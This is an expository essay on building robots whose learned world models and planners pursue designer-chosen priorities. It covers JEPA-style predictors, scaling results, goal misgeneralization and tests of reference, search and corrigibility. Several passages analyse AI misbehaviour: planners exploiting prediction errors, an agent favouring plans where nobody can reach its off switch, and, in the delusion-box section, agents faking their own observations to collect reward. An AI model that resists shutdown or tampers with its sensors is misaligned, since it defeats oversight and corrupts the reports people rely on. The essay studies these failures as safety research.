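# Building a learning system that pursues programmed priorities about the world

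## The question and the parts of such a system

Robotics, machine learning and AI safety share the problem of how to build a machine that learns about its surroundings from data and then acts on them to bring about what its designers want. Much of the learning side now works. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained a predictor on about 15,000 hours of video from real and simulated robots and used it to steer a real robot arm toward the scene in a single photograph. But a predictor gives only the likely result of a movement, so something else has to rank the results. It is still an open question whether designers can choose that ranking themselves, as priorities about how the world should be, and get a general learning system to pursue those priorities rather than similar ones that happened to fit during testing.

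A small example raises most of the difficulties. A robot arm is at a table that holds a cup and an open cardboard box, with a camera to the side. Someone tells the arm to put the cup in the box. That person also wants several things that seem too obvious to mention. The cup should not break, the arm should not hit anyone who reaches across the table, and that person's hand matters much more than the cup. All of these are part of the system's priorities, which are what the designers want it to bring about or avoid, in order of importance.

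### What the machine has to work with

The arm's controller receives only observations, which are the data its sensors deliver. Here, these are occasional camera frames and a reading of the gripper's position. The world state is how things are on the table at that moment, whether or not the sensors show it. Once the cup drops below the rim of the box, the camera frame shows a box and no cup, and it would look the same if the cup had rolled behind the box. The request was about the world state, and the camera provides only evidence about that.

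*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, uses separate symbols for the hidden state of the environment, the observation, and the internal state that a learned system infers from its past observations and actions. This internal state is a latent representation, a list of numbers that a trained network uses to encode a situation, with no human-supplied labels. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a video model that researchers at Meta adapted to a robot arm. The model encodes each frame as a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, or about 360,000 numbers in total. If the frame shows a cup, some of those numbers presumably encode it, but nobody has labeled which ones.

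A world model is a learned predictor of what follows from an action in a given situation. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) describe the usual construction in *stable-worldmodel*. An encoder turns the observation into a latent state $z_t$, and a predictor $P$ estimates the next state from that state and an action $a_t$, so that $\hat z_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t)$. Feeding each estimated state back into the predictor with the next action gives a forecast for a whole sequence of actions.

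The remaining parts are used to choose actions. An objective is a function that scores outcomes. Engineers call it a utility or a reward when higher scores are better, and a cost when lower scores are better. A planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome scores best. A policy is a rule, usually a trained network, that maps situations to actions, typically without any search at the moment of acting.

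Priorities, which are what people want, are easily confused with the objective, which is a piece of mathematics inside or upstream of a machine. Some priorities translate fairly directly into an objective. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a goal as a set of desired states plus a time condition such as "next" or "eventually", and allows goals to be chained in sequence or offered as alternatives. Examples are "eventually the cup is in the box" and "grip the cup and then release it over the box, or else fetch a person". But a goal like this is either met or missed, and an order of importance needs something finer, such as a number that makes a bruised hand worse than a broken cup and a broken cup worse than a slow delivery.

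### Once around the loop

Suppose the designers have a world model and a cost function, and the arm is waiting with the cup in front of it.

The camera delivers a frame and the encoder turns it into $z_t$. The planner then proposes a sequence of movements. In *V-JEPA 2* each movement is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation, and one for how far it opens or closes. The world model predicts the latent state at the end of the sequence, the cost function scores the prediction, and the planner goes on to other sequences. Over a horizon of $H$ movements it is looking for

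$$a^{*}_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \; C(\hat z_{H}), \qquad \hat z_{k} = P(\hat z_{k-1}, a_k), \quad \hat z_0 = z_t .$$

There are far too many sequences to try them all. A common shortcut, the cross-entropy method, draws a batch of random sequences, keeps the few with the lowest cost, draws the next batch from near those, and repeats for several rounds. The arm then carries out only the first movement of the lowest-cost sequence found, the camera takes a new frame, and the process repeats. Control engineers call this model predictive control. Replanning after every movement helps because forecasts get worse the further ahead they run, and each new frame replaces part of the forecast with an observation.

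The cost $C$ is supposed to represent the priorities. In *V-JEPA 2*, a person supplies a picture of the finished scene, the encoder turns it into numbers, and the cost is the sum of the absolute differences between those numbers and the predicted ones. For the cup, the picture would be a photograph of the cup in the box. The formula has no separate term for the cup, so a shadow that falls differently across the table can add to the cost just as a misplaced cup does.

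### Where the objective sits

The planner in that loop computes the cost of each candidate before the arm moves. An objective can also be used only during training. In the common "model-free" kind of reinforcement learning, the arm tries movements, a reward function scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts a policy network so that movements that scored well become more likely. After training, the engineers can delete the reward function without changing how the arm behaves.

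Maes and colleagues make the same distinction. Reinforcement learning optimizes a policy over many trajectories, while model predictive control solves the problem at run time, using a world model that is part of the agent. They point out that both approaches address the same control problem, and with perfect optimization the choice between them might matter little. But real training is far from perfect, and the difference matters a lot to anyone who wants to know the machine's priorities.

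In the planning machine, the objective is a function that a person can open, read and replace. If the engineers change "cup in the box" to "cup on the shelf", the planner's next search uses the new objective and the world model stays the same. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) lists among the advantages of planning that one set of learned dynamics serves different reward functions without adaptation. In a trained policy, whatever the reward function contributed is spread over the network's weights along with everything else the network learned, so changing the priorities requires more training.

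Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward in this kind of training reinforces certain ways of responding to certain situations, and that it is a mistake to read reward as the trained agent's goal. A robot arm rewarded for putting cups in boxes may learn to pursue that outcome, or something that occurred alongside it during training. A later note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, so it does not cover a planner that explicitly searches for the lowest cost.

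*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem showing that training can accept a policy that pursues the wrong goal if the situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare enough. In the cup example, suppose the box stood at the left end of the table in 99 of every 100 training runs. "Put the cup in the box" and "drop the cup at the left end" would then require the same movements in almost every run. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and 1, a policy that follows the left-end rule perfectly loses nothing in the 99 ordinary runs and at most 1 in the other, so its average reward is at most 0.01 below that of the best policy. Training that accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best can therefore accept this one. In a workplace where the box usually stands somewhere else, the arm will still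 skilfully carry cups to the left end. The theorem does not establish how often training produces such a policy.

A fair objection is that a trained policy may be more than a bundle of reflexes. Richens and colleagues prove that, in fully observable environments, any policy able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must encode a world model, and that an outsider can recover this model from the policy's choices alone. They add that the proof does not show that the policy uses the model to plan. So a capable policy could well contain something that works like an objective, but the designers would not have written it and would have to look for it.

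Making the instruction an input to the policy, as many robot systems do, does not help much either. Although this gives the request a definite place in the machine, the priorities still have none, because training has already determined how the network responds to the word "box" and how much a hand in the way changes its behavior.

Real systems often combine the two arrangements. The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2022), in slides for a colloquium talk, proposed using a planner to find good actions, then training a fast policy to imitate them. The policy saves time, but the objective shapes it only through those examples. The two arrangements can also mix by accident. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* raises the possibility that a world model trained jointly with the other parts starts to learn a policy of its own. So the objective in a planning machine has a definite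 place only as long as training keeps the parts separate, and even then it may be the wrong objective.

### Written by hand, learned, or some of each

Where the objective sits in the system is a separate question from where it came from. People fix the formula for a hand-written objective in advance, while an algorithm fits a learned objective to data, such as people's ratings of videos of the arm at work. A planner can evaluate a learned objective just as well as a hand-written one, and engineers often use a hand-written reward only as a training signal.

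Most serious proposals mix hand-written and learned parts. For example, people could write a list of scores for the arm: plus 10 if the cup is in the box, minus 100 if the cup breaks, and minus 10,000 if the arm strikes a person. People set these weights by hand, but the machine also has to detect whether a cup is present, in the box, or broken, and in practice those detectors will be trained networks. If the cup detector also responds to a picture of a cup on the side of the box, the picture will score 10 points. The cost in *V-JEPA 2* is also a mixture, since people wrote the distance formula and training produced the numbers it compares.

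A learned score can also come with written limits. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) the planner maximizes predicted reward, but only over action sequences whose predicted cumulative cost stays below a threshold:

$$\max_{a_{1:H}} J(a_{1:H}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(a_{1:H}) < d .$$

For the arm, $J$ might be a learned rating of how neatly the cup goes in and $J_c$ the expected force on anyone nearby. People set the limit $d$, but the reward and cost functions in this scheme are both learned from data, so the limit is only as good as the learned cost it applies to. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) describes the opposite division, with a hard-wired cost that training cannot alter and a trainable "critic" that predicts the cost's future values.

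The description "supplied by hand" is incomplete for an objective, because people may have supplied the formula, the weights or the limits while training supplied the things these refer to.

### Four tests

Four tests seem reasonable for judging whether someone has built such a system, and passing one does little to guarantee passing the others.

The competence test measures whether the system acts well in the physical world. The arm should get the cup into the box even with tables, cups and lighting that were not in its training data. This test belongs to the first step of the work, which is learning a world model and planning with it. Robotics papers mostly report on this test.

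The reference test is whether the objective is about the intended things: this cup, this box, and the cup really being inside. Abdel Sadek and colleagues stress that acting capably in a new situation and using that capability for the designer's goal are separate requirements. An arm that carries cups to the left end of the table meets only the first. To pass the test, the designers have to decide whether the objective concerns sensor readings or the world. If it concerns readings, covering the camera with a picture of a full box satisfies it. They then have to find the intended things in the world model, and a commenter on the *Safety Implications* post asks how anyone could reliably point to anything in a model that may be a "shifting inscrutable mess". Finally, they have to write or learn the priorities in terms of those things.

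The search test asks whether the objective still holds when the planner looks hard for a low cost. A planner keeps whichever plan scores best, so an error that makes a bad plan look good is exactly the kind of error it will tend to pick out. A short calculation shows what has to stay small. Let $C(p)$ be the cost that a plan would really incur, $\hat C(p)$ the cost that the model predicts, and $\delta$ the largest gap between them over all the plans the planner considers. If $\hat p$ is the plan with the lowest predicted cost and $p^*$ is the truly best one, then

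$$C(\hat p) \;\le\; \hat C(\hat p) + \delta \;\le\; \hat C(p^*) + \delta \;\le\; C(p^*) + 2\delta .$$

The average error does not appear in this result. A model can be accurate on nearly every plan and still predict, for one odd plan, that the cup will pass through the cardboard and come to rest inside, and the arm will try that plan. Widening the search adds plans, so $\delta$ stays the same or grows. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves a result of this type and concludes that lowering the average prediction error is the wrong target for control, partly because a planner does not query the model on its training data.

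A system with a perfect world model could still fail. If its objective gives the highest score to a cup crushed flat at the bottom of the box, better prediction only makes the system crush the cup more reliably. Checking for both kinds of failure comes after the priorities are in place and before anyone relies on them.

The correction test is whether people can still stop the arm, change its objective or retrain it without the system resisting. A system that does not resist is corrigible. The test applies to the last step, keeping the system under control once it is running. A replaceable cost function makes the objective easier to change, but it does not ensure that the system will allow the change. If the objective counts only cups in boxes, a plan in which someone switches the arm off early scores worse than one in which nobody can reach the switch. Whether this affects the arm's behavior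 depends on whether the world model represents the switch and how far ahead the system plans.

Results on the search and correction tests can therefore go out of date. An arm whose planner is too weak to find strange plans will pass the search test, and an arm whose world model leaves out the off switch will probably pass the correction test. Neither result applies to a more capable successor, so designers who improve the world model or the planner have to run the other tests again.

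## Learning a model of the world and planning with it

A robot arm can do little to control what happens to the cup unless it can predict it, so builders start with the predictor. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA both use a design called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, where "embedding" is another word for a latent representation. A conventional video predictor generates the next frame pixel by pixel, including the wood grain of the table and the flicker of the lamp. A JEPA predicts only the latent representation of the next frame, so it uses no computation on details that the encoder has already dropped.

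### Training on video and robot actions

Training usually has two stages, starting with the encoder. Meta's researchers trained the V-JEPA 2 encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid regions of each clip and trained the network to predict the latent representation of those regions from the visible ones. This required no human labels because the prediction targets came from the video itself.

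If the encoder turns every frame into the same list of numbers, every prediction is correct but the model is useless. Engineers call this collapse. They guard against it by taking the prediction targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder and, in some designs, by adding a penalty when the numbers vary too little. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, trained an encoder with and without that penalty and used it to plan in a simulated pushing task. The planner succeeded in 92% of cases with the penalty and 14% without it.

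In the second stage, the engineers usually freeze the encoder and train a separate predictor on recordings of robots. Zholus and colleagues combined 23 public datasets covering 12 types of robot, with about 2.9 million episodes and 6,700 hours of robot activity, some of it filmed by several cameras. At each step, their predictor receives the latent representations of recent frames, the robot's position and the movement it made, and predicts the latent representation of the next frame. The frozen encoder then processes the actual next frame, and training adjusts the predictor to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual representations.

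The full training loss has two halves:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 \sum_t \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_1 \;+\; \tfrac12 \sum_t \lVert \tilde z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_1 .$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. In the first half, the forecast $\hat z_{t+1}$ starts from the latent representations of real frames. In the second half, the predictor gets only the opening frames and the full list of movements, and builds each forecast $\tilde z_{t+1}$ on its own earlier forecasts. This prepares it for planning, when no real future frames exist and small errors can accumulate.

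The recorded movements are essential because a planner needs to know how outcomes depend on the robot's actions. A model trained on video alone could learn that cups near grippers tend to rise. One that also receives the robot's commands can learn that the cup rises if the gripper closes first and stays on the table if it doesn't.

### One round of the search

With the photograph of the finished scene encoded as a goal latent $z_g$, the planner looks for the $H$ movements whose predicted final state is closest to it:

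$$a^{*}_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \; \lVert \hat z_{H}(a_{1:H}) - z_g \rVert_1 .$$

To illustrate one round of the cross-entropy method, suppose the latent representation has two numbers, which happen to give the gripper's distance to the right and its height above the table, in centimeters. The gripper starts at (0, 0), the goal photograph encodes to (6, 2), and each plan is a single movement. The planner draws six movements at random from a distribution centered on (0, 0) with a spread of 4 in each direction.

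| Movement tried | Predicted result | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (5, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| (7, 4) | (7, 4) | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| (2, 4) | (2, 4) | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| (1, −2) | (1, 0) | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| (−3, 2) | (−3, 2) | 9 + 0 = 9 |
| (0, 6) | (0, 6) | 6 + 4 = 10 |

In the fourth row, the command was to go down 2 centimeters, but the world model predicts that the table will stop the gripper. The planner keeps the best two movements, (5, 1) and (7, 4). Their average is (6, 2.5), and their spreads are 1 and 1.5. The planner draws the next six movements from a distribution with that center and those spreads. The new center's distance from the goal is 0.5, down from 8 for the old center.

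Real planners narrow the search more cautiously, in case the best few samples were lucky. Zholus and colleagues keep 15% of the old center and 70% of the old spread in each round, which in this example would put the next center at about (5.1, 2.1) with spreads of about 3.1 and 3.3. On the real arm, their planner draws 4,096 sequences of five movements and keeps the best 20. It does this 15 times before the arm first moves, so it scores more than 61,000 sequences, with five predictions for each. The arm then makes two movements, the cameras take new pictures, and a shorter search of ten rounds begins. With many processors in parallel, this takes several seconds, even for the largest model.

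This cost function includes human decisions that are easy to overlook. On the real arm, the predictor received images from a side camera and a wrist camera, but the cost function gave the wrist camera a weight of zero. In simulation, the two cameras were weighted equally.

### What more computing bought

RoboJEPA is a family of eight predictors, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). To compare them, Zholus and colleagues gave each one a starting observation from an unfamiliar scene and a recorded list of movements, and measured the average error of its forecast over nine steps. For the best model at each level of computing, the error followed

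$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\,\alpha - \gamma \ln C},$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training and $E$ is a floor that remains however large $C$ gets. An ordinary power law has a constant exponent. The extra term $\gamma \ln C$ makes the part of the error above the floor shrink faster as $C$ grows. Zholus and colleagues fitted the curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters and then checked it on the two larger ones. On real-robot data it missed by 0.0006, against 0.002 for the ordinary power law.

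With their fitted constants, the floor is about 0.22, and the error above it is roughly 0.04 at $10^{21}$ operations, 0.016 at $10^{22}$ and 0.005 at $10^{23}$. The largest models are therefore close to the limit of this approach, and the researchers expect that further progress will require more varied robot data as well as bigger networks.

A low forecasting error did not guarantee good planning. In one simulated task, the gripper had to reach around a coffee machine. The first predictors had been trained to build on their own forecasts for only two steps, and smaller models often did better than larger ones. For example, the 300-million-parameter model got closer to the goal than the 1-billion-parameter model. The team then repeated the last phase of training with ten-step forecasts and sharper images. This lowered the error floor, and results in the coffee machine task began to improve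 steadily with more compute.

Simpler abilities generally appeared with less training. Moving the gripper to a chosen place took around $10^{20}$ operations of training, and carrying an object already in the gripper took about three times that. Models began to get around obstacles at around $10^{21}$ operations, and their performance leveled off at around $10^{22}$. No model trained with fewer than about $10^{22}$ operations succeeded in pushing an object across a counter.

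The pushing task is the most informative of these for building a machine with goals about objects. The arm is in the same position in the starting and goal pictures, and only a bag of flour has moved, by 10 to 15 centimeters. The arm therefore has to leave its goal position before anything improves. A trial counted as a success if the bag moved toward its target at all, which is a low standard. Below the threshold, the arm would have failed even with a perfect objective for the bag's position, because the predictor could not forecast the effects of pushing the bag well enough.

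### Results on a real arm

Zholus and colleagues then tested the models on a real robot arm, with one photograph of the finished scene as the goal and no training for the specific tasks. They ran 30 trials per task for each model. For context, they also tested π0-FAST and π0.5, two policy networks that produce movements directly from camera images and a written instruction.

| System | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
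|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 22 million | photograph | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 2 billion | photograph | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | photograph | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Larger models were clearly better at grasping and lifting. Small models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while models with 2 billion parameters or more usually held on. The larger models also recovered better from a bad first approach. The trend was weak on pick and place, where the 2-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion-parameter one by about one trial in 30, a gap that could easily be chance.

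Planning did better than instruction-following on two tasks and worse on the hardest, but the researchers warn, with good reason, against reading the table as a contest between the two. A photograph carries much more information about the final scene than a short sentence. The engineers had fine-tuned the text policies on DROID, a dataset collected with this type of arm, while RoboJEPA's training data included it as one part of a mixture. RoboJEPA's planner also only had to choose the gripper's position and opening, with its orientation held fixed, and could wait for each movement to finish.

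Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 scored zero on lifting because verbs like "lift" are rare in the training data, where most episodes are pick and place. If they are right, a person can give a policy a clear instruction and get nothing useful, because the effect of a word depends on the examples in the dataset. A planner with a goal photograph avoids this problem, but somebody has to produce the photograph. Here the team did so by running a scripted robot motion and placing the object by hand.

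### A score that comes from training

So far the score has been a plain distance between two lists of numbers. Hu and colleagues argue that this formula is a weak point in such planners, and they built a system called S-JEPA to replace it.

Their complaint is easiest to see when an action has more than one possible outcome. Suppose a firm push sends the cup 10 centimeters into the box half the time, and the other half the cup catches on a flap and doesn't move. A gentle push always moves it 6 centimeters. The goal is to move it 10 centimeters. A predictor trained to minimize squared error predicts the average result, which for the firm push is 5 centimeters. The squared distance to the goal is then 25 for the firm push and 16 for the gentle one, so the planner chooses the gentle push, which never gets the cup into the box.

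S-JEPA's predictor learns a different exercise. During training, the engineers take the latent representation of a frame that really came later, add random noise, and train the network to restore the original from the noisy version, the current situation and the movements. When it is time to plan, the goal takes the place of the later frame. The planner adds noise to the goal and measures how well the network restores it on the assumption that the arm makes a given set of movements. If those movements could plausibly lead to the goal, the restoration is good. In symbols, the score of movements $a$ for a goal $g$ is

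$$E(a \mid g) = \sum_{\tau} \lambda_\tau \, \mathbb{E}_\epsilon \, \lVert f(g_\tau, \tau \mid c, a) - g \rVert^2 ,$$

where $g_\tau$ is the goal with noise of level $\tau$, $c$ is the current situation, $f$ is the network's restoration, $\lambda_\tau$ is the weight on each level, and $\mathbb{E}_\epsilon$ averages over random draws of noise. With suitable weights, this score bounds how improbable the goal is given the movements. At the highest noise level nothing of the goal survives, so the best the network can do is return the average future, and the score becomes the old squared distance. The hand-written formula is therefore one extreme case of the learned one.

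Hu and colleagues tested the difference in a simulated maze. A wall had two doorways that looked the same, and only one was open in each trial. The planner using the new score got through in 86% of 50 trials, compared with 42% for the same predictor with the distance and 38% for an earlier planner, DINO-WM. The new score had no advantage over the distance when it was certain which door was open. Its advantage grew to 12, 31 and 44 percentage points as the odds moved to 90%, 70% and 50%. This is strong evidence that averaging over possible futures was the problem, at least in this maze.

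On a real arm, S-JEPA completed 85 of 100 trials from a goal photograph, against 60 for a conventional predictor with the hand-written distance. The trials were split equally among reaching, pushing, opening a drawer, pressing a button and picking something up. The researchers trained both predictors on the same data, including 200 recordings made on that arm. The two systems differ in both predictor and score, so the 25-trial gap can't be attributed to the score alone. Tests on a simulated benchmark called CALVIN separate the two effects. The conventional system succeeded in 27% of cases, the new predictor with the hand-written distance in 32%, and the new predictor with the new score in 46%, so the score accounts for 14 of the 19 percentage points gained.

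Making the world match a photograph is about the simplest goal anyone could give a robot, yet the obvious formula for it still hurt performance. The formula gives every number in the latent representation the same weight and treats the average of several futures as if it were one of them, and both assumptions are easy to miss. If these mistakes can happen with such a simple goal, designers who write penalties for broken cups and bruised hands should expect to make similar ones without noticing.

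The learned score doesn't solve the larger problem, though, because it only estimates how likely some movements are to achieve the goal. It doesn't account for how good the goal is or what else might happen on the way, so a bruised hand and a broken cup are still unranked. Hu and colleagues can add the scores of several goals to find movements that serve all of them, but the importance of each goal would still have to be set separately.

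The best result on the real arm, 94 of 100, came from typed instructions with no photograph. The network generates a goal latent from the sentence, and the planner aims for it. Hu and colleagues suggest this works better because a photograph fixes details the arm cannot change, while the model treats a generated goal as reachable from the current situation. That seems plausible. But people gave up some direct control over the target to get this improvement. Training now determines what "open the drawer" refers to, so the priorities that instructions supply are partly learned.

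The score is also useful only for goals a short time ahead. In a test on CALVIN data, a predictor trained to forecast half a second ahead picked out the right movement for a goal half a second away, but did little better than chance for goals one or two seconds away. A predictor trained on two-second forecasts stayed accurate over the whole range. The distance formula had the same limit. A priority about what happens a minute from now would therefore not usefully influence these plans unless the planner had intermediate goals or a much longer-range predictor.

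### Whether a capable agent can do without a world model

Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently general policy contains a world model, even if builders skip the predictor and train only the policy. Their theorem rests on fairly strict assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. Its rules never change, and the agent observes its state completely. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input. For every goal with up to $n$ successive steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

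If $P$ is the true probability that an action in some state leads to some other state, and $\hat P$ is the estimate that an outsider can extract from the policy, then for $n$ greater than 1

$$\lvert \hat P - P \rvert \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

The proof works by offering the agent choices. To find out how often the cup slips when the arm lifts it, an outsider could give the agent a goal that it can meet either by dropping the cup at most 30 times in 100 lifts or by dropping it more than 30 times. If the two options begin with different actions, the agent's first action shows which one it is pursuing. A competent agent will tend to choose the more likely one. By varying the cutoff, the outsider can find where the agent's choice switches and so estimate how often the cup slips.

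For a policy that handles goals of 101 steps with $\delta = 0.1$, the formula gives a possible error of about 7.5 percentage points for an event with a true probability of 50%. For an event with a probability of 1%, the possible error is about 1.5 points, which is larger than the probability itself. So an agent can satisfy the theorem and still have learned nothing about rare events, such as a child suddenly reaching across the table.

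The theorem does not apply to an agent that only has to produce the right result immediately after its next action. Such an agent needs no world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could extract one from its choices. But their experiments suggest that the theorem requires more competence than necessary. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered a good model even from agents they had trained that failed completely on some goals. The model's average error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

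The robot arm doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, because its cameras can't show a cup that has rolled behind the box. The theorem also assumes that the agent understands goals as sets of true world states, something the designers of a real system still have to achieve. Even so, it matters for the choice between a planner and a policy, because both may well contain a model of the world. The practical difference is whether people can find the objective in the system.

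### Robots with no separate objective

Text-instructed policies like π0.5 don't have such a place. On the real arm, π0.5 completed more of the pick-and-place trials than any RoboJEPA model, even though it has no cost function that ranks predicted outcomes. The conditions differed too much to rank the two approaches, but the result weakens one argument for planners, that nothing else works.

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently without learning an explicit representation of it. Richens and colleagues trace the idea behind such systems to this proposal. They consider it largely confirmed, because policies with no explicit world model now handle a wide range of tasks and environments.

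Designers who build a text-instructed robot give up the readable objective of a planner. A person can tell the robot that avoiding people is more important than working quickly, and it may behave accordingly, but the designers have to watch what it does to find out. The planner's readable objective is an advantage only if it covers the right things and the search doesn't exploit errors in the model.

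### An argument that such agents were far off

In April 2023, the essayist Sarah Constantin made a thoughtful case in *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer* that machines like these would take a long time to arrive. She revisits it in *Rethinking AI*. She had argued that a dangerous agent would need several things that mainstream machine learning was not on course to provide: a real model of the world, enough understanding of cause and effect to reason about the effects of its own actions, and goals that stayed attached to the same things when its way of representing the world changed. One of her illustrations was a chess program trained on a single board format, which generally could not carry its skill over to another.

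Robots would be a natural source of data about cause and effect, because they act and then observe the results. But Constantin had expected little serious investment in training them, because real-world training was expensive, training in simulation had a poor record, and conventional industrial robots were cheaper.

She later wrote that she no longer stood by the essay as written, and that the industry would probably create minds as fully intelligent as people's sooner or later. Her reasons concerned money and people more than technical results. For example, investors had put $675 million into the robot company Figure AI, and researchers with unusual ideas were getting funded. She concluded that difficulty and expense do not permanently prevent something that would be lucrative enough.

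The 2026 results supply the technical evidence that this change of mind lacked. RoboJEPA's 2.9 million episodes, which come from simulated kitchens as well as real robots, are the kind of data she had doubted anyone would pay for. The models trained on them can predict the effects of actions in scenes they had never encountered and, with enough training, what happens to an object when the arm pushes it. They predict cause and effect only over a few seconds at a tabletop, but this ability came from scaling up a fairly ordinary training method.

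Constantin still held that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it, and that a language model trained only on digital data would not invent molecular nanotechnology. The robot results fit this view. RoboJEPA is near the limit of its present data, and S-JEPA's predictor had 200 recordings from the same arm it controlled.

Constantin also still thought there was something special about goal-seeking that the models of the time lacked. She said she did not fully understand it, which makes her claim hard to test. S-JEPA's arm completed 11 of 15 chains of four typed instructions, and the larger RoboJEPA models tried again after a bad grasp, so persistence toward a given target is no longer missing. But her idea also included an awareness of one's own existence that might lead a system to protect itself, and tabletop tasks don't measure that. She left open whether a rigid utility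 function would itself make an AI ineffective in the real world, a question closer to the designers' problem. S-JEPA's results slightly support this possibility, since the fixed formula for measuring progress did worse than a learned one, but the goal itself stayed fixed in both systems.

The least tested part of the 2023 argument concerns goals that survive a change of representation. Zholus and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem when they replaced the V-JEPA 2 encoder with its successor, V-JEPA 2.1. They switched because predictors built on the older encoder did not improve reliably with size. A new encoder can change the meaning of every number in the latent representation. Their goals still worked because each was a photograph, which the new encoder could process again. A cost function written in terms of particular numbers inside the old encoder would have become meaningless.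 Storing the goal as a picture avoids that problem, but the arm is then controlled to reproduce what a camera recorded, which may not determine where the cup is.

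## Choosing what the priorities refer to: sensor readings or the world

Designers can define a system's objective over its sensor readings or over the state of the world that produces them. Reinforcement learning usually relies on sensor readings, and the consequences are easiest to work out for an idealized agent with unlimited computing power.

### An ideal agent that maximizes a signal

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined such an agent, called AIXI, in 2000. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which *Quantum AIXI* (2025) defines as an observation together with a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI starts with no information about the source of the percepts. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing them.

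After each step, AIXI drops every program whose output contradicts the history so far. It gives each remaining program $q$ a weight $w_q$ proportional to $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, so a program that is 10 bits shorter than another counts about 1,000 times as much. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the weighted average of the reward it would collect:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{q} w_q \left( r^{q,\pi}_t + r^{q,\pi}_{t+1} + \dots + r^{q,\pi}_m \right).$$

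Here $r^{q,\pi}_k$ is the reward that program $q$ would deliver at step $k$ if the agent followed $\pi$, and $m$ is the agent's last step. AIXI takes the first action of the policy with the highest value.

No computer can carry out this calculation, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, with a prediction method that makes the fewest mistakes on average across all computable environments. So if AIXI does something its designers didn't want, poor prediction is probably not the cause.

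The formula uses only the programs' rewards and weights. Suppose one program simulates a table with the cup in the box, and another simulates a table with the cup on the floor and a picture taped over the lens. If the two produce the same percepts whatever the agent does, each policy earns the same reward in both, so AIXI has no reason to prefer the first situation.

Adding a term for the cup would be difficult because the designers cannot say in advance which bits of an unknown program stand for it. One program might simulate atoms, another solid objects, and a third might only compute pixels and contain nothing that corresponds to a cup. The hypotheses all share only the actions going in and the percepts coming out.

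Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to a much wider class of objectives, partly because designers may want to specify the utility function themselves. These utilities can depend on the whole history of actions and percepts, so a designer could penalize any history in which the arm touches the camera. This improves on a bare reward signal, but the objective is still a function of the agent's actions and percepts.

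### The delusion box

An agent that acts in the physical world can usually affect its own sensors. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) represents this with a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. The world produces an observation $o^e_t$, the box applies a function $d_t$ to it, and the agent receives $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$. The agent chooses $d_t$ as part of its action. At first the box passes observations through unchanged.

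They considered four agents, all modeled on AIXI but with different objectives.

| Agent | What it scores | Uses the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each percept | Yes | The box can set the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that the goal has been reached, with a higher score for reaching it sooner | Yes | The box can produce those observations faster than work can |
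| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Yes | The box can produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about its environment | Not consistently | Observations it wrote itself reveal little about the world |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, a short calculation shows when the switch happens. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and let $\bar r$ be its average reward without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P \cdot 1$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)\cdot 1$, even if the agent earns full reward whenever there is no box. The first quantity exceeds the second when

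$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

An agent that earns half the maximum reward by honest work switches by the time $P$ passes 67%, while one that earns 90% of the maximum may not switch until $P$ passes 91%. Greater competence therefore only delays the switch, because the agent can bring $P$ as close to 1 as necessary by exploring the environment.

The goal-seeking agent can need much less evidence. Its score halves with every step of delay, so if reaching the goal honestly takes 10 steps and the box can fake success in 4, a probability of $2^{-6}$, or about 1.6%, is enough.

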